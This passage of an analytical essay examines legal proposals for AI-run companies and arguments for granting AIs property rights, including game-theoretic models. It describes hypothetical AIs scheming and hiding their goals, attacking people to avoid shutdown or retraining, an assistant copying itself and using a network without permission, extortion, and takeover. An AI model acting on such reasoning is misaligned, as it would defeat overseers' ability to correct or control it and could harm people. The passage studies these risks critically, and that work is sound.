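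Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the General Assembly. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, wrote in December that the draft had cleared a legislative subcommittee. Both reports could be true if the subcommittee reviewed the draft before its introduction. Because the draft imposes a tax and fees, it would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house to pass. The law would then expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it.

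### Argentina's company without shareholders

Current Argentine law does not provide for a company without people, El Cronista reports. The government's bill would have allowed one. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. It could sign contracts and hold assets, and human shareholders would be optional.

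If such a company has no shareholders, nobody outside it has an owner's claim to its profits. The money stays in the company, and the AI agents decide how to use it. In practice, this puts the agents close to the position of a textbook residual claimant, although they own nothing. Unlike in a sale, nobody has paid the founder a fee.

A founder could ask the company for a fixed sum out of its later earnings. But in the running example, a buyer with no money can promise a seller or lender at most 20 on average, while a founder who kept the shares, paid for the computing and read the logs could expect 40. Most people who start a business for income would therefore keep the shares. The version without shareholders would suit someone who wanted to give a business away. It could also suit someone who wanted the income without appearing as an owner and could collect it as a licence fee for the software.

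The bill would make an automated company pay from its assets for harm its AI agents cause. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a summary of their own proposal, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib approve of this rule but find it incomplete. Article 14 requires the company to declare its automation in its charter and put "Automatizada" in its name, which they call "A label, not a leash." A victim would still have to work out which company's agents caused the harm, and the bill has no registry of agents or disclosure of who ultimately owns the company. That omission would also protect the founder who collects a licence fee.

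Stanciuc reports stricter rules for the bill's most autonomous format, which resembles a decentralised autonomous organisation, a body whose rules run as code on a blockchain. A company in this format would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. That liability covers commitments made while setting up the company and ends once the company is properly registered, so it wouldn't help someone the AI injured a year later.

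In June the minister of deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, told senators that there was no reason to expect non-human companies to be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill then stalled until the governing party revived the committee debate in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). After further objections, the government decided to amend it, and *Reformar las reformas* (El Día, 2026) identifies automated companies as the main change. On 19 August, *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (iProfesional, 2026) reported that technology firms using AI would have to include a responsible person. The bill was still before the Senate at that point.

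A separate bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also require human responsibility for automated companies, and would identify their real owners. These requirements are distinct because a responsible person answers for the company but need not receive any of its profits. The government's August change therefore doesn't by itself give the profits to a human.

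### The A-corp and the money left inside it

Arbel and colleagues start with how hard it is to find out which AI did something. In their opening story, a user lets an assistant improve a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some agent in the group had used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company will claim the one that approved the plan.

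They distinguish two things a court might need to know. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a human who may be liable. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agent whose goals led to the action, so that a penalty can fall on that agent. They think thin identity is insufficient for the same reason that the law punishes a violent Walmart employee instead of only holding Walmart liable. The employee knows what he is planning and can prevent the harm by not doing it.

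An A-corp would be a company run by an AI manager and owned by humans, who must disclose their ownership. The government issues the company a secure digital key, which the owner gives to the manager. Without the key, nothing an AI does counts in law as an act of the company. The manager can grant other AIs limited permissions, and the company can own money and computing power, which an AI needs whatever its goals are. If the manager shares the key with an AI whose goals differ from its own, that AI may spend the company's resources or incur a fine, so the manager has a reason to choose its associates carefully and monitor them. Companies that fail to do this should eventually run out of money, so the survivors will tend to have coherent goals.

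An AI-run company whose profits belong to its human owners is legally an ordinary company with a hired manager. But the argument about incentives assumes that the manager loses something when the company does. If the owners withdraw all the profits as soon as they arrive, an AI with other goals has little reason to care how large they are.

Suppose the company has at least 200, enough to compensate the injured outsiders in full, and the same precaution now sets the AI back 8 in progress on its own goals but costs the company nothing. If the AI expects to be able to use a fraction *s* of the company's money, it gains 16*s* from the precaution, so it will take it only if *s* is at least one half. If the owners withdraw three quarters of the money, the AI skips the precaution no matter how much money the company has.

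So if the AI's goals differ from the owners', the A-corp gives it a reason to behave well only to the extent that it has something like a residual claim. The owners create that claim by leaving money in the company and reduce it whenever they take a dividend. The incentive also works only if the AI spends some of the company's money on its own purposes, which the owners of an ordinary company would consider theft.

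A more favourable interpretation is that the AI wants money only to do its task. CLS Blue Sky Blog gives managing a vending machine as an example of such a task. An AI that wants only to run the machine well needs money for stock and repairs, so a fine would make its goal harder to achieve. It is then like a department head who guards her budget. She has a reason to avoid waste and lawsuits, but she isn't a residual claimant, because her employer keeps the profits and can cut the budget. This arrangement is more comfortable for the owners, but it works only if they have already given the AI a goal they approve of.

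The selection argument is weaker as a reason to think humans will be protected. A company may survive because its AIs agree with each other, even if they don't agree with its owners. If two A-corps are equally profitable, the one whose AIs persuade its owners to take smaller dividends will have more money for a bad year. Owners could counter this by closing companies that keep too much money, if they can tell useful saving from hoarding.

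The state's power to revoke the key has limits too, because revocation only matters to those who check the key before dealing with the company, as a bank or customer might. The AI could still pay a server host in cryptocurrency if the host doesn't check. Arbel and colleagues expect honest trading partners to ask for the key, but they don't think voluntary adoption will be enough, so they would make registration compulsory in high-stakes areas such as finance and healthcare.

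### Companies with nobody to imprison

In December 2026, Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute published a critique of what they call machine corporations, or M-corps. Markovic reports that they argue these companies would have corporate rights without much of the usual accountability, because software can copy itself and cannot be imprisoned. An M-corp faces at most a fine or dissolution.

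Suppose breaking a rule earns 30 and carries a one in five chance of a fine of 100. An M-corp gains 10 on average by breaking it. A human who owns an identical business risks the same fine, but also has a one in five chance of going to prison, which she considers as bad as losing another 100. She would lose 10 on average by breaking the rule, so she obeys it.

A fine above 150 would also deter the M-corp if it had the money to pay. The asset-shifting in Hoel and Aguirre's argument is therefore more troubling than the lack of anyone to imprison. In their scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. If the M-corp in the example can keep all but 20 of its assets out of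 the regulator's reach, the expected fine is 4, and raising the official penalty doesn't change that. Zucca's rule of adding up liability across entities under common control would help, but only if a court could establish common control and reach the assets.

Hoel and Aguirre also expect trouble proving intent, because the evidence would be in reasoning logs that might contain billions of documents. The Delaware draft partly solves this by presuming that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training, and that it intended its acts and any consequence a prudent person would have foreseen. A plaintiff suing an AIC therefore wouldn't have to find the decisive line in the log. But these presumptions would apply to companies that had volunteered for the sandbox, not to a thousand companies registered abroad.

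Their main remedy is to require every company chartered or operating in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable human who has real control over it and is responsible for its conduct. They would also create a national registry linking each AI agent to a human supervisor, ban AI reasoning that people can't read, and increase liability for developers of opaque agents. International anti-money-laundering standards could cut off banking access for companies that refuse to comply.

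Hoel and Aguirre, like the Delaware draft's supporters, worry about companies moving offshore. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez offer a supervised alternative at home, which attracts companies willing to accept supervision. Hoel and Aguirre would instead apply their rule to foreign companies that trade in the country, which at least addresses those that aren't willing. They admit that they don't know how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another.

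They also leave open how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Even a figurehead might deter some crimes. In the example above, someone who understood the risk of prison would want at least 20 to accept it, which would turn the M-corp's gain of 10 into a loss of at least 10. But someone desperate or badly informed might accept 5, and the M-corp would still gain 5 from the crime.

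Giving the responsible person real control but no share of the profits creates a different problem, because they will veto some worthwhile plans. Suppose a lawful plan would earn the company 20 but carries a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken prosecution, which the person would pay 500 to avoid. They face an expected loss of 5 and gain nothing, so they will veto the plan even though the company's gain exceeds that loss. A quarter of the profit would just make up for the risk. A human owner who receives the profits and answers for the company already has a reason to weigh the profits against the risk.

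American states have so far passed narrower measures. At least four prohibit AI personhood, according to Markovic, who relays Hoel and Aguirre's objection that an M-corp would be an ordinary company run by software. The objection is right about control, because a personhood ban leaves an AI free to make all of a company's decisions. But the ban does restrict ownership. An AI that isn't a legal person can't hold shares or buy a business in its own name, which rules out the textbook sale of the business to the agent.

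Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend a claim for harm by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A victim still has to prove the rest of the case and find a defendant with money. But the law could matter a great deal for a company without shareholders, because whoever built or modified its AI could still be sued after the company's own assets had run out.

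### Which designs sell the firm to the AI

None of these proposals has an AI use its own money to pay a fixed fee for a business. The original Argentine bill comes closest to a sale in its effects, because a company without shareholders could leave both the profits and the decisions with AI agents. This is closer to a gift of the firm, since the founder keeps no claim and the agents put up no capital. Hoel and Aguirre's rule would prohibit such an arrangement, and the August amendment at least moves towards their position.

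Legally, the A-corp hires the AI as a manager, but in practice it may give the AI part of the residual claim. The size of that part depends on how much money the owners leave in the company and whose purposes the AI spends it on. An owner who wanted the AI to be only a manager could take regular dividends and set a fixed budget, though this would also weaken the incentives that are supposed to make the AI police its associates.

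Under the Delaware draft, the AI is plainly a hired agent unless the company's owner, called the member, chooses otherwise. The operating agreement can restrict the member's own rights, and the draft doesn't protect the member's right to dissolve the company at will from change. The member could apparently give up that right and let the AI alone decide when to pay out profits, which would leave the member owning a company whose money it couldn't withdraw. The power to retrain the agent seems to survive such an agreement, because the draft treats it as an exception to what the agreement governs. The applicant would also still have to be able to terminate the agent when officials ended the trial.

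An owner has little reason to go this far. The owner would still have to keep the company adequately capitalised, so it might have to add 180 after an accident while the AI decides whether to pay the owner anything.

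## The case for letting AIs own property

An owner has little commercial reason to let an AI keep a company's money, but some writers think people would be safer if AIs had money of their own. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the most detailed case in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Under their proposal the AI would hold the property, unlike in the A-corp, which they proposed with Arbel and which has human owners.

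Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that can plan strategically, has goals that people don't share, and is "moderately" powerful, meaning that people can't reliably control it but it can't be sure of winning a fight against them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that granting an AI "property rights" could mean giving it the reward function that goes with the results of its work. Selling it the firm would then amount to giving it people's true utility function. Salib and Goldstein assume that nobody has managed to give an AI that function, and they use "property rights" to mean rights that a court would enforce.

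### Why each side would strike first

The law treats an AI as its developer's property. If an AI shares 40 per cent of the developer's goals, the developer will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and may legally do so. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, and the state would take the developer's side. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by people include shutting the AI down or retraining it, and attacks by the AI include anything that stops people from pursuing their goals.

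| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and people each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attacker gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. Both therefore attack and end up with 2,000 between them, instead of the 6,000 they would have had if neither attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

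Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the payoffs could be ordered differently. If leaving each other alone gave each side 6,000, for instance, neither would attack unless it expected the other to. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

A legal guarantee against deletion may not prevent conflict. Suppose the guarantee leaves an obedient AI with 1,500 and people with 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that amount satisfies both, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000.

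### Peace through trade

Trade can succeed where the guarantee fails because it creates new value. An AI might supply a vaccine formula in return for computing power, which it then uses for its own goals. A court can enforce a contract of this size but not a peace treaty, because a successful attack would leave nobody to sue. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each honest exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack.

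They would give AIs the right to make contracts, to own property, and to sue over wrongs such as deliberate destruction, with fair hearings in those cases. They would withhold rights to self-improvement, reproduction and comprehensive privacy, and they take no firm position on political rights. The right to sue is the one that bears most directly on human correction. A developer that deletes a misaligned AI today is disposing of its own software, but under these rules it might owe the AI damages. (Alexander and Simon's off-switch procedure is one attempt to reconcile such rights with shutdown.)

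*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes making an AI's ownership of its weights, and of the computing resources it needs to exist, as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. An AI with that protection would have less to fear from people. But courts couldn't take its computers to compensate those it harms, and the threat of seizure couldn't deter it from causing harm.

Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic also depends on patience. They leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges before peace pays. But to an AI with a discount factor of δ, an endless series of exchanges is worth only

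3 / (1 − δ),

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, the AI can discount the future by at most about 20 per cent a year, and that has to include any chance that trade will end for other reasons. A less patient AI would attack however many exchanges were still to come, unless the gains from trade grew over time.

Salib and Goldstein also assume that an attacker forfeits everything it has earned. In a shorter version of their model, each of three rounds of trade pays 4 and a successful attack pays 10. Trading in all three rounds earns 12, which is more than the 10 they treat as the attacker's total. But if an AI kept its earlier earnings, it could trade twice, then attack, and end up with 18. Elsewhere they correctly note that peace requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. This also means that a long history of profitable trade offers no protection against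 an attack once little trade is left to come.

War remains possible even in the version Salib and Goldstein favour. An AI that expects people to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AIs rights before AIs are dangerous, so that AIs have a reason to expect peace.

### Whether AIs would stop hiding their goals

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett argues that denying AIs legal freedom gives them a reason to deceive. An AI that reveals its own goals risks being retrained or shut down, so it will pretend to share its developer's goals. If it could own property and make contracts, it might do better by bargaining openly. Barnett's example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If its abilities are roughly human, it risks deactivation by committing fraud, but it could safely earn money and buy paperclips. If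 AIs do share people's goals, Barnett thinks people would lose little from the policy, because the AIs could give their earnings away to people.

One commenter compared letting AIs own property to giving burglars money so that they needn't sneak in at night. However much the law allows, an AI that wants something it forbids still has a reason to deceive. Suppose an AI could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pathogen, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught and losing everything. On average, it would still end up with 1.2 times its original wealth.

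Barnett replied that lawmakers can draw the line so that most AIs gain more by obeying, and cited the political scientist James Fearon's work on why rational parties can usually find a bargain that both prefer to war. The commenter answered that the bargain here would be extortion, because the AI could take money for not releasing the pathogen and ask for more five minutes later.

Barnett is persuasive about AIs that want only what money can legally buy. Wealth also makes deterrence possible. In the pathogen example, a chance of detection above 50 per cent would be enough to deter the AI. But an AI that owns property still has a reason to hide its goals if people will retrain it once they know them. Barnett's proposal includes self-ownership, which would address this, but people would have to give up the power to retrain an AI just when they have learned that it is misaligned.

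### Paying an AI to confess

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes a more limited deal. A schemer is an AI that hides its goals and works against its developers' safety efforts. An early schemer has little chance of taking control and expects more capable AIs, probably with different goals, to replace it, so it may prefer a deal with people. The developer would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security holes it knew of. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side. The AI could then spend it on anything harmless.

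*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* compares several ways of paying AIs and ranks pay for labour as the worst, because the most valuable thing an AI can offer is information, especially about its own misalignment. One alternative is a prize for convincing evidence of misalignment, such as $1 billion that the AI could spend under supervision. The paper roughly estimates that if a company promised 10 per cent of its equity for such payments, the risk of an AI takeover might fall by about a hundredth of its current level, or 0.1 percentage points.

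Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* offers some evidence of how a model responds to real money. It describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks. In some cases an objection came with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. When the researchers offered a deal, Claude accepted more than 75 per cent of the time, and they paid the $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish. This suggests that being heard may matter more to a model than payment, though the model may only have learned to voice objections when invited.

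Transformer points out that prizes can also give an AI a reason to scheme and keep the evidence, if it can sell each proof of past scheming for $5,000. Salib adds that confessing may still leave the AI worse off, since its developers may then modify it or decline to deploy it.

### Whether peace requires AIs to own businesses

An AI that trades a vaccine formula for computing power, or wins a prize for a confession, receives a fixed payment for a service and not a residual claim. The difference matters in the running example, where efficient work costs the AI 40 and brings in 80 on average.

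| Arrangement | People get on average | AI gains on average |
|---|---|---|
| AI buys the project for 40 | 40 | 0 |
| AI buys the project for 30 | 30 | 10 |
| People pay the AI 50 for an effort of 0.8 | 30 | 10 |
| People pay a bonus of 50 for a success | 20 | 10 |

The textbook sale at 40 gives the AI an excellent incentive to work and no reason to keep the peace, because the seller has taken the whole surplus and the AI loses nothing if trade stops. To give it something to lose, people have to leave it part of the surplus. They can do that with a wage just as well as with a low sale price, provided they can check its effort. (If they can't, the bonus still leaves the AI with 10, although the project then earns less.)

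A residual claim could still help if it gave an AI a broad stake without control. Redwood Research describes delayed payment as giving an AI equity in a future that people control. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. An AI with small holdings in many companies would also have a stake in peace, because it would lose money in a war, but it couldn't run any of the companies. Selling the firm to the AI gives it a concentrated stake and usually control as well.

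The safety argument therefore depends on AIs gaining from peace, and possibly on their holding savings, but not on their owning the businesses they run. Salib and Goldstein's right to property would presumably allow an AI to buy a business. A legislature could instead allow AIs to have bank accounts and service contracts but bar them from owning voting shares. An AI that only wanted computing time would lose little under that restriction.

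The safety and incentive arguments also differ over how much an AI should want. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares AIs with dogs. A hungry dog works hard for food while its trainer is watching, but may go looking for a spilled stash when the trainer isn't. Feeding it first makes it less likely to raid the stash but also less responsive to treats. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* similarly notes that a developer who satisfies an AI's wants unconditionally has less left to offer it in a deal. A residual claim motivates an AI only if the AI wants more money, so giving it enough beforehand may make it safer but weaken its incentive to manage the property well.

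### Whether an AI could believe the promise

People can break their side of any of these deals. Developers control most of what an AI sees, can erase its memory of a negotiation, and routinely test it with invented scenarios. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers an offer of half of all future resources. If there is a 50 per cent chance that people keep the promise, and the AI halves the value again because it can't trust the evidence, the offer is worth only 12.5 per cent of future resources to it. That might dissuade an AI with a 10 per cent chance of taking over, but half of all future resources is an enormous amount to promise.

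A company also can't promise what it doesn't control. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that people today can't commit far-future resources, and favors deals that both sides can complete and check soon. The foundation in Redwood Research's proposal helps somewhat, because the AI then has to rely more on the foundation's trustees than on the developer. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have suggested that developers attach an "honest" tag to genuine offers and compensate AIs they deceive in safety tests. Developers could then keep using fictional tests without the tag, but a single false use could ruin the tag's value.

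Salib and Goldstein regard early legislation as more convincing than words, because people would give up the profit from forcing weak AIs to work for nothing. But they also reassure readers who fear that AI rights would be irreversible, writing that if AIs did something frightening, people would probably unite against them and the rights wouldn't prevent this. That is a good reason to be less afraid of granting the rights, but it also gives AIs less reason to trust them, since a peaceful AI could lose its property because of what a different AI had done. Political support can also disappear quickly, as it did for Argentina's plan for companies without people.

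### Trade when AIs no longer need people

Even if people keep their promises, the argument still requires AIs to want something from them, and AIs may eventually do every job better. Salib and Goldstein answer this objection with the theory of comparative advantage, which holds that hiring someone less capable can be worthwhile if your own time is worth more elsewhere. An AI might maintain its servers better than any person could, but if the work would use computing time worth 100 to it, it gains by paying a person anything less than 100 to do it.

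The person must also be able to live on the wage. If she needs 20 units of energy and each costs 1, a wage of 50 is ample. If AIs bid the price of energy up to 6, she needs 120, and no wage suits both sides. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that capable AIs would relieve the energy shortage, perhaps with fusion, and would instead be short of specialised chips, which people don't need to survive. That is possible, but the problem would return if AIs kept building chips until electricity ran short again.

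They suggest two ways to prolong the peace. The law could forbid AIs to improve at certain tasks that people still do better, although people would lose the benefit of those improvements. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. This would give even an AI with no use for human labour a reason not to attack, but it relies on a threat instead of trade.

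An AI could also use its earnings to become powerful enough to attack people safely. Salib and Goldstein answer that war is practically certain without rights, so in the worst case rights delay it and make it more destructive. Their answer depends heavily on war being that likely. Suppose people would lose half of all wars with a moderately powerful AI, and that granting rights creates a 40 per cent chance that it becomes overwhelming and defeats them. Rights then make people safer only if the chance of war without rights is above 80 per cent.

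Peace can also leave people with very little. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 of 100 units of resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each expects 40 from fighting, so any division that gives both sides at least 40 is better than war. But if the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, it expects 72 from a war and people expect 8. Both sides still prefer a deal, but people now get between 8 and 28.

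### Losing influence without a war

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any AI attacking or planning to take over. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending, taxes and cooperation. As AIs replace people in these roles, that dependence weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI businesses has less reason to care whether its citizens consent, and those who control the businesses can use their money to change the rules in their favour.

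Banning AI ownership wouldn't be enough to stop companies from replacing their workers with AIs, because human-owned companies could do that too. But it would keep the profits with people, even if only a few of them, whereas AI ownership would remove that last source of income and influence.

Suppose people own 90 per cent of all wealth and AIs own 10 per cent. Wealth earns 10 per cent a year. People spend half of what they earn, while AIs reinvest everything. After about 47 years the AIs own half of all wealth, without breaking a law or cheating anyone.

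A defender of AI property could fairly point out that people in this example are ten times richer than when they started. That would be a good answer if they cared only about goods that AIs can make more of, but it is weaker for things in fixed supply, such as land, and for political influence, which depends on how much others can spend.

Salib and Goldstein propose legal duties to limit the political danger. AIs would have to disclose information to regulators and could not invest in weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if it had not yet caused harm. They also note that foreign companies have contract and property rights in many countries but cannot vote. But courts can enforce these duties only while people still control the courts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that control to weaken as AIs take over more of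 the economy. The duties also do not restrict ordinary saving, which is enough to create the political danger in the example.

A tax could stop the AIs' saving from increasing their share of wealth. If people taxed AI wealth at 5 per cent a year and spent the proceeds, human and AI wealth would both grow at 5 per cent, and the AIs would stay at a tenth of the total. But the tax would also take half of what the AIs earn from peace. An AI that expects to keep a tenth of all wealth has less to lose by attacking than one that expects to own half.
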